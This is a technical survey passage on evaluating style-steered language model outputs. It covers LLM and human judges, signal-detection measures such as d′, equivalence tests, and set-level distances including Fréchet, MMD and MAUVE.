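Judges may also favour text by their own model family. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) shows one way to check for this. Three people and a language-model judge scored the same sample of submissions, which participants had written with GPT or Claude models. The judge's average score was higher than the people's by 0.33 for GPT submissions (3.85 compared with 3.52) and by 0.16 for Claude submissions (3.56 compared with 3.40). The paper expresses doubt that the difference between these gaps is real.

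GPT-4o didn't show an obvious preference for its own text in Cho and colleagues' tests. It rated Claude's TICL imitations above GPT-4o's, and it picked GPT-4o's default prose over the author's real text in only 2.5% of student comparisons and 6% of news comparisons. It may have helped that the judge was asked which text was closer to the exemplars, not which was better. A smaller preference could still change the result when two texts are close, so it is safer to use a judge from a different model family than the steered model.

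### Scoring by likelihood

A language model can also score an output by its probability, without giving a verdict. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, put the examples in a model's prompt and measure the probability the model assigns to the candidate. A high probability means the candidate looks like what should come next after the examples.

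A near copy of an example would also be probable, so they subtract a penalty:

score = log P(candidate | its task, examples) − [log P(one example | its task, the other examples, candidate) − log P(that example | its task)]

The logarithms are averages per token, and the example in the brackets is the one whose task most resembles the candidate's. The bracketed term is how much easier that example is to predict once the model has seen the others and the candidate. Suppose a copied text scores −0.5 on the first term and has a penalty of 2.0, while an original text scores −1.0 and has a penalty of 1.2. Their totals are −2.5 and −2.2, so the original text gets the higher total despite being less probable.

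Lee and colleagues tested this on seven sets of reasoning problems. Choosing among five answers this way raised accuracy by 8.2% relative to a random choice. They didn't test imitation of a style, where the penalty could do harm. A good imitation of the first translator should make the translator's own pages easier to predict, and the formula would lower its score for that. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with reasoning, since a large penalty can reflect patterns that the candidate legitimately shares with the examples.

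### The rubric inside the example-based judge

The prompt for Cho and colleagues' judge includes both examples and a list of eight aspects to consider: length, format, paragraph structure, sentence structure, punctuation, syntax, voice and diction. The prompt is therefore partly a rubric, a written set of scoring criteria. The list doesn't cover, for example, a translator's habit of cutting difficult sentences, so the judge may miss that habit even if all five examples show it.

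The list is also in the prompt that TICL gives the model when it writes, so the imitator works from the judge's checklist. (The judge's five exemplars also come from the texts that TICL learned from, which raises a separate problem of circularity.)

Cho and colleagues say the list made the judge more accurate, but their published comparison covers only the number of exemplars and the explanation. Accuracy rose as the judge saw more exemplars, so the exemplars evidently convey a good deal that the list doesn't.

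Results from a prompt-optimising method called OPRO show how little a list of style advice can convey to an imitator. OPRO searched for the instruction that would bring the model's texts closest to the author's, as measured by the style embedding. It found sensible advice, such as using rhetorical devices and simple sentences. But without any examples in the prompt, the resulting texts never beat the real author in either collection, whichever model wrote them.

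### What written criteria leave out

Scoring against a carefully written rubric can still fail, because human raters also apply unwritten conventions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave several language models the same criteria without examples and compared their scores with human labels on seven public benchmarks.

The clearest case is a set of 258 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, which two trained raters had scored from 1 to 5. Level 3 for grammar is defined as "Some errors in grammar and usage", and level 2 differs only in having "many" errors. Of the three main language-model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human grammar score on 1.6% of essays, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 19.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 3.5%, while the two raters matched each other on 50.4%. On average, the judges scored grammar between one and two levels too low.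 They did much better on cohesion, where the levels are defined by features a reader can identify in the text, such as transitional words. They matched 36% to 45% of the human cohesion scores, and the raters matched each other on 45%.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters had learned in training how many errors are normal for a learner of that age, and read "some" accordingly. Adding one level to every score raised the three judges' accuracy across all six traits from 14–30% to 47–60%, so much of the error came from scoring a level too low rather than from failing to see which essays were better.

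Chatbot conversations gave similar results. Two collections used the same wording for the criterion of an interesting reply, but raters gave the top mark 59% of the time in one and 35% of the time in the other. The judges scored 0.7 to 1.0 levels too low in the first collection and at most about 0.3 levels too low in the second. The raters seem to have judged each reply against the others in its collection.

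Some of the raters' conventions contradict the written rubric. Two of three raters called an answer about televisions "entirely accurate" although it wrongly claimed that LED sets create images with light-emitting diodes. The language-model judges marked it down for that error, as the rubric required.

Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory because they worked out the conventions after looking at the judges' mistakes. Habits the models share from training, or a tendency to avoid top marks, could produce the same pattern. The Decider, a classifier-like model, received the same criteria but no examples, and it still matched the essay labels about as often as the raters matched each other (51.0% against 51.4%).

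*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) also reports a mismatch. Language-model judges were stricter than human experts about whether a text satisfied a rubric item, probably because they treated partial fulfilment differently. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) treats mismatch with the human scale as a recurring failure and aligns the judge's scores with human scoring conventions. That correction requires human scores, which a publisher with twenty pages of a translation doesn't have.

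Examples might supply the missing conventions, because a few real essays at level 3 show what "some errors" means for these learners. Rao and Callison-Burch propose testing this with example essays for each level. When the target is defined only by examples, the examples have to supply the conventions anyway. Five pages by the first translator show how often that translator normally writes an awkward sentence, which no fluency criterion would specify.

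### Examples compared with written criteria

A clean test would have the same judge score the same texts twice, once with criteria alone and once with examples alone. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, but they added examples to a rubric instead of replacing the rubric with examples. Their judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, scored school essays on separate traits. The edited rubric added three scored essays (one high, one medium and one low) and some extra context. The table shows the judges' agreement with human graders on an argumentative essay task, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the essays identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

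| Trait | GPT-4o, criteria only | GPT-4o, examples and context added | Llama, criteria only | Llama, examples and context added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

GPT-4o improved on every trait. Llama, which had started ahead of GPT-4o, improved on none and dropped on four, though the drop on conventions was not statistically significant. Across all their experiments, which also covered how well models follow instructions, Huynh and colleagues conclude that representative examples and added context tend to raise agreement with people. Since they added both at once here, we can't tell from the table how much the examples contributed.

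The number of examples may matter too. The original rubric for a single overall score came with 10 to 18 scored essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on the same task from 0.437 to 0.387 and barely changed Llama's.

Huynh and colleagues also compared scoring all the traits in one request with scoring each trait in a separate request. Separate requests gave slightly higher agreement on four of the five traits for both models. Cho and colleagues' judge fills in all eight aspects in one reply, so its earlier assessment of a text's length, for example, could influence what it writes about the voice.

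Rewording the criteria seems to help less. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most, and attached passing and failing examples to about half of the rewritten clauses. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with human experts (a change of −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting randomly chosen clauses, with examples attached to more of them, left the judges slightly closer to the experts than rewriting the disputed ones, though the difference could be chance.

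## Human forced-choice and discrimination tests

People can take the same test as the language-model judge by reading some exemplars and a steered output, then saying whether one person wrote them all. Human readers cost more than the model and get tired, but they are also a publisher's audience. Researchers who study perception and memory have several designs for such tests, each suited to a different question about steering.

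### Four designs

In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the reader sees a few examples and two candidates, and must pick the candidate written by the same author as the examples. A reader who guesses is right half the time.

In an ABX test, text A comes from one source, text B from another, and text X from one of the two. The reader says which source X came from, and guessing is correct 50% of the time.

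In a triangle test, two of three texts share a source and the reader picks the odd one out, so a guess is right one third of the time. A taster can be given two identical cups and a different one, but two identical texts would give the answer away. The evaluator therefore has to use different passages, and the reader has to ignore differences in subject.

In an old-new judgement, the reader studies the exemplars, then sees new texts one at a time and says whether the same author wrote each one.

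Whether steering changed the output, moved it toward the target or reached the target depends on which texts the evaluator puts side by side.

| Question | Texts to compare | Design | Result if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the output change? | Steered and unsteered outputs | Triangle | Readers find the odd one out more than a third of the time |
| Did it move toward the target? | Steered and unsteered versions of one passage, with exemplars | Two-alternative | Readers pick the steered version more than half the time |
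| Did it reach the target? | Steered version and the author's own version, with other exemplars | Two-alternative or old-new | Readers do hardly better than guessing |

A weakness of the middle row is that readers may pick the steered version only because it is stranger. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They steer text and images toward one end of a pair such as happy and sad, then show a steered and an unsteered output in random order. They ask either which output is happier or which is sadder, with equal probability, so a scorer that always picks the stranger output is right only half the time on average. Their main scorer was a language model, which agreed reasonably well with human raters. With two translators, the evaluator would ask at random which version sounds more like the first or which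 sounds more like the second.

ABX is most useful for checking whether the readers can tell the translators apart at all. Readers see a page by the first translator (A), a page by the second (B) and another page by one of them (X), and judge which translator X is by. If they can't tell, their failure to fault a steered page means very little.

### From percent correct to d′

The same reader will score differently on each test design, so percentage scores from different designs aren't comparable. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tests, provides a common measure called d′ ("d-prime").

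Suppose each text gives the reader an impression of how well it fits the exemplars, and these impressions vary from text to text along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then d′ is the gap between the average impression from genuine texts and the average from the others. In a two-alternative choice, the reader picks the text with the stronger impression. The difference between two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, which leads to

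d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

where z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p below it. If readers are right 76% of the time, z(0.76) is 0.706, and 1.414 × 0.706 gives a d′ of about 1.

*Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences*, a study of memory in older adults, uses a more general version, d′ = [z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)]/√2, which accounts for readers who favour one position. Here a hit is choosing the first text when it is the right one, and a false alarm is choosing it when it is not. Because z is infinite for a perfect score, the study replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. A reader who gets 20 out of 20 counts as 97.5% correct, with a d′ of 2.8.

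The table shows what a reader with a d′ of 1 would score on each design. The last column gives roughly how many independent judgments an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of ruling out guessing at the one-sided 5% level. The ABX figures assume that the reader first decides which of A and B is which and then places X, and the triangle figures assume that the reader picks the text that seems furthest from the other two.

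| Design | Guessing | Score at d′ = 1 | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-alternative | 50% | 76% | 20 |
| Old-new, no bias toward either answer | 50% | 69% | 40 |
| ABX | 50% | 60% | 150 |
| Triangle | 33% | 42% | 200 |

A triangle test needs about ten times as many judgments as a two-alternative choice to detect the same difference. But nobody has to say what the difference is, so it suits testing whether steering changed anything. An evaluator who has exemplars to show can use the two-alternative choice instead and collect far fewer judgments.

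For an old-new judgement, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), with no √2 factor. The two rates have to stay separate because a reader may lean toward one answer. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers guessed whether a doctor or a chatbot wrote each answer. They correctly identified 154 of 160 human answers and 112 of 160 chatbot answers, so they were right 83% of the time. If "human" is the answer to detect, the hit rate is 96% and the false-alarm rate is 30%, because 48 chatbot answers were judged human. So d′ = 1.78 + 0.52 = 2.3. Readers with the same d′ and no leaning toward "human" would have been right about 88% of the time. *Perception of Arm Position in Three-Dimensional Space* prefers d′ to percent correct because such leaning affects percent correct.

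The share of chatbot answers that passed as human, 30%, depends on the readers' leniency as well as the quality of the answers, so it is not enough to report that figure alone. Evaluators of steered pages likewise need to report the pass rate of the translator's genuine pages alongside that of the steered pages.

### When readers cannot tell

If readers fail to tell steered pages from the translator's own, the pages may be alike. But the test may also have been too small, the passages too short or the readers careless.

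Suppose readers pick the genuine page in 54 of 100 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 64%, so readers could be guessing, or they could be right nearly two times in three. If they pick it in 540 of 1,000 comparisons, the interval runs from about 51% to 57%, which rules out guessing, and the difference would be significant in a conventional test. Yet the larger study is much better evidence that the pages are nearly alike, because it rules out any large difference.

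An equivalence test is more useful because it checks directly whether readers' scores are close to guessing. Before collecting data, the evaluator sets a margin, the range of scores that would count as close enough. With a margin of 40% to 60%, the steered pages pass if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside that range. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end.) If readers identify the genuine page in 54 of 100 trials, the interval is 46% to 62% and the pages fail, but with 540 of 1,000 it is 51% to 57% and they pass. The margin needs a lower limit because a score of 35% would mean that readers usually take the imitation for the genuine page, as they might with a caricature.

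The evaluator has to fix the margin in advance, or they could widen it until the result fits. The margin should also be narrow enough to exclude near misses. If readers can tell the second translator from the first only 58% of the time, a limit of 60% would let the second translator pass as the first. However, narrower margins require more judgments. When readers can't distinguish the pages at all, an 80% chance of passing takes about 210 independent judgments with a margin of 10 points on either side of 50%, and about 860 with a margin of 5 points.

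Studies that find no significant difference often leave open whether one exists. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 mental health clinicians blindly rated advice from an AI and from a human expert, in 104 pairs. The difference in scientific quality wasn't significant (p = 0.10), but the odds ratio in favour of the AI was 1.53 (95% interval 0.92 to 2.53), so the AI's advice might have been clearly better or marginally worse. The study fell short of its intended sample size, and a later calculation showed that it could detect only odds ratios of about 1.6 or more.

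### Imitations of named authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the largest reader study of literary imitation. It tested prompting and fine-tuning rather than steering, but its design would also work for steered outputs. The researchers asked 28 writers from American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, among them Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Each writer received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of the content of a real passage not included in the excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage to imitate.

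Readers then compared one human and one AI imitation, in random order, without knowing which was which. For style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation that better captured the author's voice. For quality, they saw only the pair and chose the better-written one. The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

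The published odds ratios look dramatic because they divide the odds that a reader chose the AI text by the odds that a reader chose the human text, which squares the ordinary odds. Among MFA readers, the odds ratio for style was 8.16 in favour of the fine-tuned AI. The square root of 8.16 is 2.86, so readers chose the AI text 74% of the time. The table shows all the results as percentages. The fine-tuning percentages match the probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues give, and the conversion for prompting is the same.

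| Readers | Question | Prompted AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on a companion study with the same number of expert judges, who preferred the human text to the prompted AI text in 82.7% of cases. That matches 124 of 150 pairs, so the figure may count each pair once, by majority vote among its three expert readers. A majority vote makes a moderate preference look stronger. If three readers each independently choose the human text 73% of the time, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

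General readers saw no difference in style between the prompted AI and the human imitators, but they thought the AI wrote better. Asking which text is better may therefore mislead an evaluator who wants to know which is closer to the exemplars.

The 74% result shows only that the fine-tuned model came closer to the author's style than skilled human imitators did. The imitators worked from 20 excerpts and a description, while the model had learned from everything the author had published. To show that the model matched the author's style, the researchers would have had to pair its output with the real passage and give readers other pages by the author for reference.

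The number of judgments can also give a false sense of precision. The fine-tuned models produced one excerpt per author, so the 2,160 style judgments cover only 30 AI texts. Adding readers would show more precisely what people think of those texts, but not how well the method does on others. It helps that readers favoured the AI on style for 29 of the 30 authors.

### Readers of steered text

Few studies have asked people to judge steered text against exemplars. Tran and colleagues ran one such test, in which readers preferred the team's steered rewrites to TinyStyler's in 114 of 185 judgments. Three people judged each of 70 items, which contained a target exemplar and one rewrite by each method, in random order. They could choose either rewrite, "tie" or "neither".

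A reader who may answer "tie" isn't making a forced choice, so the formula for d′ doesn't strictly apply, and the win rate depends on how the evaluator treats ties. Of the 210 judgments, 25 were ties. Dropping them gives steering a win rate of 61.6%, splitting them evenly gives 60.2%, and counting them as losses gives 54.3%. The "neither" option lets a reader say that both rewrites missed the target. The published counts add up to 210 without it, so either nobody chose it or the counts include it under ties.

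The 185 judgments weren't independent, since three people judged each item. Treating them as independent would give an interval of about 55% to 69%. Tran and colleagues accounted for this and reported a slightly wider interval, from 53.3% to 69.7%.

Other studies of steered text use ratings and named targets. The largest of these, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), has over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Raters saw five of six emotions grow more intense as the steering strength increased, but found the text less clear at high strengths. This suggests that a reader test at a single strength may miss the point at which steering begins to damage the text.

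### Text first, then the instruction, then the concept

The most carefully documented protocol for rating steered text is in Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, from October 2026. Its 23 raters scored 296 responses to ten named concepts, such as fishing or islands, from four steering methods and the unsteered model. Each response appeared on three screens, and raters couldn't go back:

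- The response alone. Raters scored its fluency from 0 to 2, ignoring its content and formatting.
- The response and the instruction that the model had received. Raters scored how related the two were.
- The response and the concept. Raters scored how fully the concept was present, even if it didn't belong in the answer.

The order keeps one judgement from influencing the next. A rater who knows that the text is supposed to be about fishing may judge an awkward sentence about trout more leniently or more harshly. Each rater scored 17 or 18 responses in about half an hour and never saw two responses to the same instruction.

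Xenos and colleagues had raters score two items with known answers before the test. One repeated the same sentence three times and had to get 0 for fluency, and the other was unsteered and had to get 0 for the concept. They excluded anyone who failed either.

They also had to reword the instructions. The top mark on the original scale required "more natural integration" of the concept, and raters took this to mean that the concept should suit the topic. Steering toward fishing puts fish into answers about unrelated topics, so these raters marked down successful steering. The new wording explained that "natural" referred only to how the sentences incorporated the concept.

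Raters still agreed least on the concept, giving the same score 55% of the time, compared with 71% for fluency and 67% for relatedness to the instruction. Only 94 of the responses had more than one rater, so the study is better evidence about the ranking of the five methods than about any single response.

For a target defined only by examples, the third screen could show exemplars in place of the concept. But Xenos and colleagues excluded concepts made of function words (such as "the" and "of") or punctuation marks, which matter a great deal for style. They did so because successful steering toward these concepts looks the same as damaged text, so a response full of commas could be either.

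A Reddit user who writes in capitals and leaves off the full stop would lose marks for fluency on the first screen, even though these habits are part of his style. One remedy is to mix genuine held-out exemplars into the items. If raters give the user's own posts 1.2 for fluency and the steered ones 1.1, the steering has hardly damaged the text, even though ordinary prose might get 1.9.

### Ordinary readers, experts and machines

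Untrained people are often poor judges of who wrote a text. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* cites a study in which participants recognised human poems 53% of the time and did worse than chance on AI poems. General readers in the study of named authors also disagreed widely with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa for style with the prompted AI was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the MFA readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

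A low kappa doesn't always mean that readers were careless. Suppose every reader chose the AI text 80% of the time regardless of the pair. Two readers would then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), but kappa would be 0 because that is the agreement expected by chance. This may be why general readers had a kappa of only 0.26 on the style of the fine-tuned AI, although they favoured it 80% to 20%.

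Chakrabarty and Dhillon also found that lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a text was easy to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The experts' reasons are closer to what a publisher means by a translator's manner.

Machines can detect differences that people miss, but they aren't always the better judges, because a difference that only a machine can detect may not be part of the target. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted imitations, while general readers chose those same imitations for style about half the time. Suppose a publisher wants readers to hear the first translator's voice, and experienced readers who have studied the translator can't tell the steered pages from the real ones. A difference in how often the pages use "which" and "that" then hardly matters, though it would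 matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the steering would fool a forensic linguist.

For most literary targets, the judgment of well-prepared readers should count for more than a classifier's, provided the readers first show that they can recognise the author. In the TICL study, three annotators recognised the author on 85% of pairs of genuine student texts.

### Preparing the readers

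Readers can partly learn to tell human text from AI text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, people saw pairs of texts, one human and one AI, and some received feedback on their answers. They found the human text more readable only about 30% of the time, yet tended to assume that the more readable text was human. Those who got feedback partly unlearned this assumption, while those without feedback mostly kept it.

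As with the contrast set, each training pair for a steered translation should contain one passage by the first translator and one by the second, or readers will learn to spot machine prose rather than to tell the translators apart. The evaluator can give readers the right answer after each training pair, test them on new genuine pairs without feedback, and then show them steered pages.

These tests use up exemplars, as training a classifier does. If eight of a publisher's twenty pages go into the steering vector and six into training the classifier, six are left for the test, and a reader who guesses will get at least five right about one time in nine. Pooling several readers' answers helps measure how well readers do as a group, but the test still covers only six pages.

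Fatigue also limits the number of judgments. In the study of named authors, each style comparison required reading up to 1,350 words (the real passage and two imitations), which takes more than five minutes at 250 words a minute. Readers worked in batches of ten, and the MFA writers earned $100 per batch for style comparisons and $75 for quality comparisons. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, which would catch only those who barely looked. They also required a short written reason for every choice, flagged reasons that were generic or contradicted the choice, and excluded anyone who used AI to write their reasons.

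Using only the shortest items, as Tran and colleagues did, reduces the reading load but gives readers less style to judge. A test could instead use fewer, longer passages and more readers, and repeat a few genuine pairs at the beginning and end of each session. If readers are less accurate on those pairs at the end, tiredness has probably also lowered their accuracy on the steered pages, making the imitations look better than they are.

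## Comparing the set of outputs with the set of examples

Readers in forced-choice tests judge one steered page or one pair of pages at a time, as do most classifiers, similarity models and language-model judges. A steered model can pass all of these tests and still fail to imitate the author, because each page may be plausible on its own while the pages are far more alike than the author's. Detecting this failure requires comparing the whole set of outputs with the set of examples.

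### Every text passes but the set fails

Suppose half of the examples of an author's writing are dialogue and half are description, and a model steered toward the author writes only dialogue. If the dialogue is good, a scorer that rates one page at a time will pass every page.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out that a model can maximize its average on any per-text score by producing its best-scoring text over and over. This works because the average score of a set can't exceed the score of its best text.

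Franca and Tong demonstrated this with generative perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a fixed language model. Researchers often treat a low value as a sign of quality. Franca and Tong wrote a program that repeatedly prints the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, so every output is the same meaningless list. The table compares this program with real web text and two trained models. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the outputs share with each other, and MAUVE, explained below, compares whole sets.

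| Source of the texts | Perplexity (lower is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | MAUVE (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained model | 20.7 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M, a trained model | 19.3 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| The 400 tokens | 19.6 | 1.000 | 0.004 |

Judged by perplexity alone, both CoBit-M and the token list beat Plaid.

Steering can narrow a set in the same way. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo-2 models toward four concepts, including toxicity and sycophancy, at ten strengths. They measured the variety of each set by compressing its texts together, since repeated material compresses well. In seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, variety fell as steering strength rose, with correlations as strong as −0.93. For sycophancy on the smaller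 model, variety rose with strength (+0.73). Vocabulary variety within each text fell much less, so someone reading the outputs one by one might not have noticed that the set had narrowed.

These were named concepts, and steering toward a style may have different effects. However, *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) found that steering generally made texts in low-resource languages more varied when the prompt contained no examples, though some vectors reduced variety in Gemma-2-27B.

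The variety of the unsteered outputs may explain part of the disagreement. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that these models tend to settle on a single output whatever the sampling settings, so a vector that disrupts this tendency could add variety. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), unsteered models' essay feedback and maths problems were 66.2% more homogeneous than human-written ones on Self-BLEU. Evaluators should therefore measure the variety of the unsteered outputs too, or they may blame steering for a lack of variety that was already there.

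### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance summarises each set by its average and its spread. For a single measured habit, with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the squared distance is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

If the examples average 12 words per sentence with a standard deviation of 6, and the outputs average 12 with a standard deviation of 2, the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations is 0 + 4², or 16. A 12-word sentence is ordinary for this author, but the author also writes sentences of 3 and 25 words, and the model almost never does.

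For embeddings, the averages become lists of numbers and the spreads become covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, as in the Mahalanobis profile of an author. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, gives the formula as

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The Fréchet formula uses only averages and spreads, so it ignores the shape of a distribution. Suppose the exemplars' sentences have 6, 6, 6, 18, 18 and 18 words, and the outputs' have 2, 10, 10, 14, 14 and 22. Both sets average 12 with a standard deviation of 6, so their Fréchet distance is 0, even though the author's sentences are all either short or long and most of the model's are in between. The Wasserstein distance does account for shape. In one dimension, the evaluator sorts both lists, subtracts them position by position and averages the squared gaps to get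 the squared distance. Here every gap is 4 words, so the squared distance is 16.

Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) extended this sorting method to whole texts in *SOL*, by repeating it along many random directions through the activations of every token. (Some steering methods, such as *LinEAS* (2025) and the one that Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, minimise a Wasserstein distance between activations during training, so a low distance afterwards is weaker evidence for them.)

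The larger problem for a publisher with twenty pages is sample size. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and two sets of 20 texts come from the same distribution. The average of 20 values has a variance of 1/20, so the difference between the two sets' averages has a variance of 2/20 in each dimension. Summed over 768 dimensions, the squared difference comes to about 77, when the true value is 0. A real shift of one standard deviation in 20 of the dimensions would add only 20.

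The spread term is even worse, adding roughly 1,300 more, because a set of twenty texts can vary along at most 19 directions and the directions of two small sets barely overlap.

Generating more outputs removes only part of the error, because the example set stays small. With 5,000 outputs and 20 examples, the term for the averages is still about 39. Reducing the embedding to 10 dimensions would cut the original 77 to 1, but the comparison would miss any differences in the other 758 dimensions.

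### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't need a covariance matrix. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two texts, usually computed from their embeddings:

MMD² = (average k between two exemplars) + (average k between two outputs) − 2 × (average k between an exemplar and an output)

If the sets are alike, the three averages are equal and MMD² is 0. For the model that writes only dialogue, we can use a crude kernel that is 1 for two texts of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two random exemplars match half the time, two outputs always match, and an exemplar matches an output half the time, so MMD² = 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

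The simplest estimate of MMD² is also biased in small samples. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) explains that the bias comes from comparing each text with itself, and that leaving those comparisons out removes it. In a set of 20 texts, 5% of the comparisons are between a text and itself, and these score 1. If the others average 0.6, the within-set average rises to 0.62, and two sets from the same distribution get an MMD² of about 0.04 instead of about 0.

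*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that the Kernel Inception Distance, an MMD measure for images, was designed partly to avoid the Fréchet distance's problems with small samples. It removes the bias but not the chance variation, so an MMD² estimated from twenty exemplars can still be well above or below its true value.

### MAUVE

MAUVE is a widely used score built specifically for comparing sets of text. The evaluator embeds all the texts, sorts them into clusters of similar texts, and records what share of each set falls into each cluster. Call the exemplars' shares P and the outputs' shares Q. For every λ between 0 and 1, the evaluator forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plots the point

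(e^(−c·KL(Q‖R)), e^(−c·KL(P‖R)))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares is from another, and c is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if the shares are identical. Sets with no cluster in common get the lowest possible score, which is 0.5 when c = 1 and about 0.004 when c = 5, the usual setting. The token list in the table above also scored 0.004.

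The usual rule is one cluster for every ten texts, so 20 exemplars would give only two clusters. Suppose one cluster is dialogue and the other is description. A set of outputs that is all dialogue scores 0.28 with c = 5 but 0.89 with c = 1, a high score even though the model misses half of the author's range.

Larger sets don't make the score dependable either. Kornhardt and colleagues found that MAUVE hadn't settled even with 5,000 texts. In Franca and Tong's tests, every model scored higher with 128 texts per side than with 1,024, and the gap between the best and worst model on web text shrank from 0.62 to 0.36. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of stand-ins for confidential counselling conversations, reports that MAUVE instead rises with sample size. Either way, two MAUVE scores are comparable only if they use the same set size, number of clusters and c.

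Length also affects the score. When *GEMCo* split its real conversations at the median message length, the short and long halves scored only 0.060 against each other, although people had written both. Deshpande and colleagues found that stronger steering mostly shortened the smaller OLMo model's responses and lengthened the larger one's, so a falling MAUVE score could be due to length alone.

The standard version also takes its embedding from a text's last token. When Kornhardt and colleagues put random tokens at the beginnings of texts, the score did not reflect the damage.

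Their own distance agreed better than MAUVE with people's ranking of eight systems by how human-like their text was. With GPT-2 Large as the embedding model for both, its rank correlation was 0.881, compared with 0.857 for MAUVE, but this is the smallest difference possible with eight systems. Replacing GPT-2 Large with the newer Dream raised the correlation to 0.952, which suggests that the choice of embedding matters more than the choice of distance.

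### The classifier two-sample test

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) proposed a more direct comparison. The evaluator trains a classifier to tell the examples from the outputs and measures its accuracy on texts it hasn't seen. If the two sets come from the same distribution, accuracy should stay near 50%, so accuracy close to that level is a good sign for the steering.

Unlike the closed-set classifier that labelled gibberish as human, this classifier has the outputs as one of its classes. It would quickly learn to recognise gibberish, and this would count against the steering. For the model that writes only dialogue, the best possible classifier labels every dialogue an output and every description an exemplar. It gets all the outputs and half the exemplars right, an accuracy of 75%.

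Classifier accuracy is easy to interpret, but *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that it can be surprisingly high when a small difference appears in every dimension. Suppose the outputs differ from the exemplars by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 768 independent dimensions. Nobody would notice the shift in any one dimension, but the best classifier would be right about 92% of the time. So an accuracy near 100% shows that a classifier can easily tell the sets apart, but not that readers would notice or care about the difference.

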